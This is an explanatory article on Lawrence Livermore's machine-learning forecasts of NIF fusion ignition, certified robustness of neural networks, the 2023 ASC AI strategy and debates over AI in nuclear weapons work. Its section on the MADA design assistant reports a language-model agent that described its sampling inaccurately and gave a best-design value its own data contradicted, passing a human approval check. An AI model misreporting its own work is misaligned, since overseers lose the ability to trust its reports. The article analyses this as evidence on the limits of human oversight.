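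The first four figures for the December shot are close enough to be versions of one forecast, but the 74 percent seems to be an improved model's estimate, made after the result was known. Kelli Humbird, who leads the CogSim group in Livermore's fusion program, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised its figure from 50 to 70 percent. Those numbers match the model's probabilities of ignition before and after the revision, although Gizmodo calls the change an increase in accuracy. None of these accounts explains what the team changed, or whether the December result influenced the changes.

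Days before the shot, the team's forecast was about a 50 percent chance of ignition. However, Gizmodo wrote that the model "accurately predicted" the shot and gave it a 74 percent chance, and a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notice on the study said that the model had successfully predicted ignition days ahead.

The figures for the older design differ even more. Depending on the account, the new design was about 3, 7 or 14 times as likely to ignite as the older one. None of the five shots of the older design ignited, but that hardly helps show which figure is right. Five failures in a row would happen 39 percent of the time if the true chance of ignition was 17.3 percent, and 70 percent of the time if it was 7 percent. The model was also built using data from those shots, so they don't test it independently.

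### How much one success proves

A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

48 percent: (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27

74 percent: (1 − 0.74)² = 0.07

A forecaster who knew nothing and always answered 50 percent would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the 48 percent forecast. The revised model appears to do far better, but one event is weak evidence for choosing between the two. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability the revised model gave the result divided by the probability the first model gave it, is only 0.74/0.48, or about 1.5. Someone who thought the two models equally credible before the shot should afterward assign 61 percent probability to the revised one, and only if its makers built it without knowing the result.

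If 74 percent were the true rate, it would take a little over 20 shots of the same design, on average, for the results to favor it over 48 percent by 20 to 1. Humbird told Gizmodo that NIF can make a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year.

The result is stronger evidence about the design. If the thicker capsule had been no better than the old one, with the same 7 percent probability, the result would have been about seven times less probable than the team estimated. With the laboratory's other pair of figures, 17.3 and 50.2 percent, the ratio falls to about 3. This is moderate evidence that the new design was better, but conventional simulations had already led the designers to expect an improvement.

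Those simulations are the natural comparison for CogSim, and they came closer to the actual yield of 3.15 megajoules. After the September shot, the designers calibrated HYDRA to its result and calculated that a round implosion would raise the yield at least 2.5 times, from 1.2 to about 3 megajoules. The CogSim forecast averaged about 2.5 megajoules. But HYDRA's figure assumed a round implosion, while the CogSim average also included cases in which something went wrong, and the machine learning estimated how likely those cases were. Spears said that the actual yield fell toward the upper end of the range that the model had given a 50 percent probability. That is a good result, although even a model with exactly the right spread would miss that range half the time.

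Humbird drew the same conclusion in the laboratory's article, saying that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." She hoped to repeat the exercise on the next several shots.

### The shots that followed

The team did so in 2023. In the summary of their talk that November, Kustowski and colleagues wrote that they had adapted the method to later experiments, which "begin to form a validation set". They went further in their slides, writing that subsequent shots with the 2.05-megajoule laser "validated the predictions". They plotted those shots against the predicted spread, including the region to which the model assigned a 50 percent probability, but did not list the yields or say how many shots fell inside that region.

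That count matters because a forecast can also be too cautious. If every shot landed in the 50 percent region, the model's uncertainty estimates would be too large. A good check would also need the forecast made before each shot, since the team was changing the method over time.

In July 2023 the laboratory repeated the December design with a better capsule and small changes to the laser pulse, and got 3.88 megajoules. Kritcher and colleagues note that this implosion was more lopsided in one respect than December's, which supports the claim that the design tolerates flaws. Dennis Whyte, an MIT fusion scientist who was not involved, told Popular Science that it was "extremely heartening" to see ignition repeated (*How a US lab created energy with fusion*). The repeat is stronger evidence for the design than for the CogSim probabilities, because a success is only slightly more likely under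 74 percent than under 50.

The team has also used the method to compare untried designs. In one example, Kustowski and colleagues gave three designs ignition probabilities of 74, 83 and 93 percent. For the second design, the middle half of the predicted yields ran from 2.8 to 7.3 megajoules. That range is too wide to be much use for predicting a single shot, but the forecasts can still help designers choose the option least likely to fail.

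Forecasting had not become routine by 2024. Humbird, Gaffney and Kur, in *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments*, wrote that developing "truly predictive models" of these experiments "continues to be a challenge", and announced their first tests of extrapolating from 1.9 to 2.2 megajoules of laser energy. Los Alamos researchers had begun to supplement the forecasts from HYDRA and CogSim with ones from a different code, xRAGE. Their summary, *Pre-shot predictions and post-shot analysis of high yield implosions*, reports that NIF shots now routinely release more energy than the laser delivers, but remain hard to predict because they are so sensitive to capsule flaws and uneven drive.

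### From fusion capsules to warheads

Livermore's article on the forecast says that ignition "lends credence" to using CogSim in stockpile stewardship, and Spears told the laboratory's magazine that researchers were already using it there (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). Ignition forecasting and stockpile stewardship both involve using large codes to simulate an implosion and a fusion burn, with few experiments and conditions that instruments can only partly observe. The forecast shows that a surrogate can apply information from one set of experiments to a modified design quickly enough to be useful, and give a sensible range of outcomes.

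The forecast worked because the laboratory had fired almost the same shot five times, and the variability model learned from the differences between those shots. Warhead assessors have no comparable set of nuclear tests, because the archive consists mostly of single explosions of different devices. But they can repeat non-nuclear experiments on parts of a warhead, and the method might carry over to those fairly directly.

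The change from the old fusion design to the new one was also small, with about 7 percent more capsule thickness and 8 percent more laser energy. This matters because the inferred inputs can hide errors in the code. If HYDRA leaves out some process that lowers the yield, the inferred inputs will compensate with more mixing or a weaker push. The forecast may still be right for a similar design, where the same correction works, but wrong for a different one. Weapons designers had this problem with the adjustable numbers in their older codes. An aged or newly manufactured warhead could differ from the tested devices in ways that no earlier experiment could have revealed.

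The fusion test was in one respect harder than warhead assessment. The capsules of 2021 were on the ignition cliff, where tiny flaws changed the yield by a factor of several, while warhead assessors look for a wide margin between expected performance and failure. A model that predicts well near the cliff might do better farther from it. But that helps only if the assessors know how wide the margin is, and they depend on simulations to estimate it.

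A warhead also requires more confidence than a NIF shot. A 50 percent chance of ignition was good news at NIF, where a failed shot would have used some time and money and supplied more data. A warhead's chance of failure has to be very small. There would be no full-scale tests to check this, and even ten successes in a row would be weak evidence, because a device that fails 5 percent of the time would pass ten straight tests about 60 percent of the time.

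Ignition helps stewardship more directly by making a new kind of experiment possible. In June 2025 a team led by Los Alamos achieved ignition at NIF with a hohlraum that has windows around its middle, releasing 2.4 megajoules. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025), this expands the range of possible stockpile stewardship experiments. Measurements from such shots could help validate parts of the physics in a warhead simulation and in any surrogate trained on it.

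## The argument over trusting AI in weapons work, 2022 to 2026

While Livermore's fusion team was checking its networks against laser shots, other researchers at the laboratory wanted rigorous guarantees about how a network would behave before anyone relied on it. They call this assured machine learning. The laboratory classes many of its most important applications as "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision could endanger people or cost a great deal.

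### The case for guarantees

In a 2022 article in the laboratory's magazine, *Science & Technology Review* (the issue titled *Getting to Carbon Neutral*), computational engineer Ryan Goldhahn and computer scientist Bhavya Kailkhura describe two weaknesses of neural networks. The networks are opaque because they learn their own way of processing data, and even their designers don't always understand how they reach a decision. They are also brittle, so a network that sorts clean images almost perfectly may fail badly when someone rotates an image slightly. According to the article, these weaknesses make networks hard to trust in uses that include materials research for stockpile stewardship, though most of its examples are cameras and self-driving cars.

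In Kailkhura's group, a "Red AI" team tries to fool neural networks to learn where they fail. In one line of work, the team altered training data in ways that existing systems could not detect, which greatly weakened the guarantees of leading image classifiers. A "Blue AI" team develops defenses backed by mathematical proof, an approach known as certified robustness.

A network is certifiably robust at an input x if its output stays within a stated bound for every change to x up to a given size. For a surrogate g that predicts a number, this means

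|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

where R is the certified radius and ε is the most that the prediction can move. For an image classifier, the condition is that the label doesn't change at all. The word "every" separates a certificate from an ordinary test. A researcher who tries a million small changes and finds no failure may have missed the one that matters, while a proof covers them all.

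One way to get such a proof is to calculate the steepest slope the network can have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent change in an input can never move the prediction by more than 3 percent. If engineers know the input to within 2 percent, the prediction can't move by more than 6 percent. An assessor could add that figure to the uncertainty, U, in a margin calculation.

The magazine article gives no certified radii, so a reader cannot tell how large a disturbance Livermore's networks could withstand. It reports that predictions remain resilient outside the certified radius, but the certificate does not cover disturbances that large.

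### What a certificate leaves out

Kailkhura said that one of the group's tools "essentially guarantees that the AI will do the right thing". That claim is too strong for a model of nature, because a useless network that gives the same answer to every input would still have ε = 0 and an unlimited radius.

The gap is easy to see in the algebra. If r is what would really happen, the error of the network at a changed input is

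r(x + δ) − g(x + δ) = [r(x) − g(x)] + [r(x + δ) − r(x)] − [g(x + δ) − g(x)]

The certificate limits only the last bracketed term. The first term is the error at the original input, which has to be measured. The middle term is how sharply the real physical system responds to the change in input, which analysis of the network cannot determine.

Small flaws sometimes change the yield sharply, as they did when NIF tried to repeat its August 2021 shot. A surrogate model certified to predict nearly the same yield despite small flaws would have been wrong about the repeats, even though its certificate was valid.

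Certificates are better suited to other jobs, such as measuring 3D-printed parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a camera system that uses machine learning to do this layer by layer. The likely disturbances are blur, glare and small shifts of the camera, which are the kinds of change the Blue AI team studies, and inspectors can measure a sample of the parts by other means. For a surrogate of an aging warhead, the larger worry is that the simulation it approximates may be wrong.

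### The 2023 strategy and its two conditions

A year later, the Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program published its plan for the technology, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023). The plan lists six Livermore staff, including Spears, among its authors and contributors.

Machine learning surrogates have run up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation "with only limited degradation in accuracy", which would let designers explore options that once took too much computing. Neural networks could screen parts for defects, much as they help doctors read scans. Language models trained on classified records could help find the cause of a fault in a stockpiled weapon, and a knowledge assistant could teach new designers about earlier work.

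But Ahrens and colleagues also write that the mission needs more trustworthy models than almost anyone else does, and that much of industry checks its models less rigorously. They want to combine existing methods of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification with newer work on bias and on explaining model predictions. LLNL's Vidya project similarly aims for "validated and explainable" machine learning. Until researchers settle these questions, the strategy would "restrict AI systems to validated solutions or to a human-in-the-loop workflow" when the results inform high-consequence decisions.

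They define neither condition. If "validated" has its usual ASC meaning, someone must have compared the model with measurements for the use in question. That is possible for a material property or a component that engineers can test, but much harder for a whole warhead.

In practice a team might use the surrogate only to search, then rerun the most promising candidates in a simulation that others have already validated. This is safer but gives up much of the speed. Suppose a team trains a surrogate on 3,000 simulations, screens 10,000 designs in a thousandth of the usual computing time, and reruns the best 20 in full. The computing time equals that of 3,000 + 10 + 20 = 3,030 simulations, so the job is about 3.3 times faster than simulating every design, rather than 1,000 times faster. With a million designs the total rises only to 4,020 simulations, and the job is about 250 times faster.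 The rerun also can't reveal errors in the simulation itself.

The annual assessment already depends on expert judgment, but a human in the loop can catch a network's mistake only by comparing its answer with something independent, such as an experiment, a full simulation or a rough hand calculation. Otherwise, the reviewer can judge only whether the answer looks plausible, and surrogates learn to produce plausible answers. The reviewer also needs enough time to check the answer and enough authority to reject it.

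Because the two conditions are joined by "or", either is enough, so a team could use an unvalidated model for a high-consequence decision as long as a person took part. Ahrens and colleagues also expect machine learning to help "reduce design margins in environmental specifications prior to experimental data being available". These specifications cover the conditions that a weapon must survive, and reducing a safety margin before the measurements exist is hard to reconcile with validation.

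### A design assistant built from language models

The strategy was written mostly with single-task networks in mind. By 2025 Livermore researchers were building agents, which are language models that can plan a task and operate software to carry it out. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MADA that designs fusion capsules. MADA has no published connection to warhead design, although ASC helped pay for the work.

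MADA divides the job among several agents. A planning agent takes a request in ordinary English and breaks it into tasks. A simulation agent edits the input files for MARBL, a Livermore physics code. A job management agent submits the runs to a supercomputer, monitors them and restarts those that fail. An inverse design agent analyzes the results and proposes the next designs. Each agent can use only a fixed set of tools, because the researchers found this more reliable than letting the agents write arbitrary code.

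The inverse design agent can also train a surrogate, called Professor, on about 3,000 MARBL runs. Training takes about an hour on four processors. Professor uses the thicknesses of five capsule layers to predict how density, temperature and other quantities change throughout the implosion. An earlier surrogate of this kind made a prediction in about two microseconds, while the simulation took five minutes.

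In the main demonstration, the system searched for capsules whose fuel would get hot and dense enough for runaway fusion. It tried 20 designs at a time on Professor and used the resulting plots to choose the next 20. One design crossed the threshold in the first batch, 15 did in the second, and all 20 did in the last. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary optimization program would have succeeded too. They see the system's advantage as flexibility, since a designer can state a goal in words and discuss the results with it.

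People set the goal and the allowed ranges, and they can read the agents' messages to one another. In the published example, the user told the system to show its plan, wait for approval and then run the whole batch without pausing. The 2023 strategy calls for this kind of human-in-the-loop workflow, and readers can see from the published record how well the human check worked.

The agent said it had chosen the first 20 designs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into 20 equal intervals, takes one value from each, and shuffles the values so that the variables don't rise and fall together. The designs in the table don't fit that description, but the batch went ahead with them. Two of the gas radii, 210 and 216 micrometers, fall in the same interval, and the next interval has none. In the first ten designs, all five thicknesses increase together.

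The final answer has a similar problem. The agent named a best design and gave its peak areal density, a measure of how tightly the fuel is squeezed, as 0.21 grams per square centimeter. The last batch included a design with the same five thicknesses and a recorded value of 0.18. The 0.03 difference is as large as the whole spread among the 20 designs in the batch, so the ranking means little. A likely cause is that the agent estimates numbers by looking at plots.

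These slips did no harm, because nearly all the late designs were well past the threshold and no one was preparing to build one. But they show that approving a plan is a weak safeguard unless the person checks the details. Shachar and colleagues say that using the method for real experiments would require calibrating to experimental data, quantifying uncertainty, accounting for the simulation's errors, and validating against measurements.

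Such checking will get harder as the systems get faster. Jonathan Belof, one of MADA's developers, told R&D World that designers would go from running ensembles of simulations to "ensembles of ideas", with hundreds or thousands of concepts in parallel instead of three or four. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 concepts would take a designer about four working weeks, so in practice people would read a summary, probably written by an agent.

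### The call for speed

Peer-Timo Bremer, deputy director of Livermore's AI Innovation Incubator, has argued for moving quickly. The slides for his 2025 talk, *A National Security AI Platform*, call for a "Manhattan Project II" that would give the United States a decisive lead in AI for national security, science and energy by 2028. One goal is to surpass adversaries in "weapon design, production, and reaction time". His reason is that "we are in a race, and China aims to win".

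The same slides list what still "needs additional advances": surrogate modeling, failure detection and uncertainty quantification, and validation and verification. Bremer adds that language models will not meet many of the needs of simulation. He has worked on software that detects when a network inside a running code has become unreliable.

The two positions are compatible, since a faster program could also pay for faster work on validation. But Bremer sets a date for the lead over rivals and none for the methods that would show whether the results are right. He doesn't say in the slides whether to delay the target or proceed without those methods if they aren't ready in time. He was also making a case for money, asking for "activation and funding now".

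Kim Budil, Livermore's director, said at an event in June 2026, which OpenAI published as *Building the Future of AI* (2026), that the laboratory had trained people to approach high-consequence work deliberately and conservatively, for good reasons. But she added, "It's not really fit for purpose in this environment," and asked how the laboratories' methods could be trusted and also keep pace with the threat. But one of the speakers argued that validation and verification matter more for AI than for ordinary simulations, whose results scientists can at least trace to the physics they put in.

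### What officials say about warheads

Officials say openly that they want AI in warhead work, but they give few details. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 2025, Dave Beck predicted that AI would become "an indispensable tool" for the NNSA, citing materials discovery, design optimization and advanced manufacturing. Beck was then a nominee and said he was not privy to the agency's work on AI. He now runs its weapons programs, according to his official Department of Energy profile.

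Brad Wallin, who manages Livermore's weapons program, spoke more cautiously in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*. He said that El Capitan was already having a big impact on design and assessment through faster three-dimensional simulation, but that exploring AI on the machine was "something we're just jumping into now". Bremer's slides list weapon design and certification among the areas where Livermore's AI is already delivering results. Both may be right, since Wallin was speaking of one computer, but neither says which decisions have depended on a neural network.

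In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experiments through AI. Its first demonstration was Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation Developed Using AI* (2026), the vehicle cost one-fifteenth as much as with traditional manufacturing and took one-seventh as long to develop. Livermore contributed modeling and helped optimize the payload.

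In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), NNSA administrator Brandon Williams presents the vehicle as a model for future systems. He says its designers used a commercial AI model on classified computers with no outside connection. He thinks AI can do good in designing warheads, but he separates that work from the decision to use them, which is reserved for the president. In his view AI may assist the people who make decisions, but they must still supply the expertise and answer for the results.

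Aires Tide is good evidence that AI can shorten a design project. It is much weaker evidence about warheads, because engineers tested the vehicle by dropping it twice from 32,000 feet in May 2026, and they can't run an equivalent test on a warhead. Williams also wants to field new, tailored nuclear weapons quickly, beyond those now planned. The further these designs depart from those tested before 1992, the less useful the old data are for finding a surrogate's mistakes.

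### The critics of the Genesis Mission

Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group based in Livermore, published a critique of the laboratory's part in Genesis in 2026. The laboratory leads ten of the program's first projects and contributes to 19 more. The group asks the laboratory to disclose the projects' cost, location and any connection to nuclear weapons. It infers that most of the laboratory's AI work is related to weapons because about 89 percent of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027 is for weapons activities. The budget figure alone can't establish that, and the laboratory says the ten projects include biology and Earth science. The group is more persuasive in its narrower argument that research described as basic science can strengthen the same staff, computers and models that weapons designers use.

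Much of the critique concerns the laboratory's workers and neighbors. An AI summary that missed a hazard or relied on an outdated record could leave workers without the right protection. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports in its annual review that it is already using AI to streamline safety analysis at Superblock, its plutonium facility. The group also fears that AI will speed up weapons work while public oversight remains slow and limited.

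Tri-Valley CAREs accepts that the Department of Energy and Livermore have acknowledged the need for human oversight and careful validation, but it wants them to adopt specific rules. It calls for clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent verification and validation, a written record of uncertainty, and accountability when an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong. The group argues that oversight requires more than a scientist or manager looking over a model's output. MADA's sampling table supports this view, since a user could approve the plan without noticing that it didn't match its description.

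Livermore's general statements address the worry but not these demands. They don't specify what evidence a model needs before its output can support a decision about a warhead, or who is responsible for a mistake. The laboratory says it emphasizes "trust, validation and responsible use", and describes its newer agents as working with human guidance and validation. Budil adds that the laboratory is making sure it deploys the tools "responsibly, securely and for meaningful mission impact".

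Secrecy makes independent validation difficult but not impossible. Although people without clearances can't examine a surrogate trained on classified simulations, JASON members reviewed the 2023 strategy, and the outside experts who already take part in the annual assessment could test a surrogate on simulations and experiments that its developers had never seen. Such a review would meet part of the group's demand for independence, though the public would still have to trust the result.
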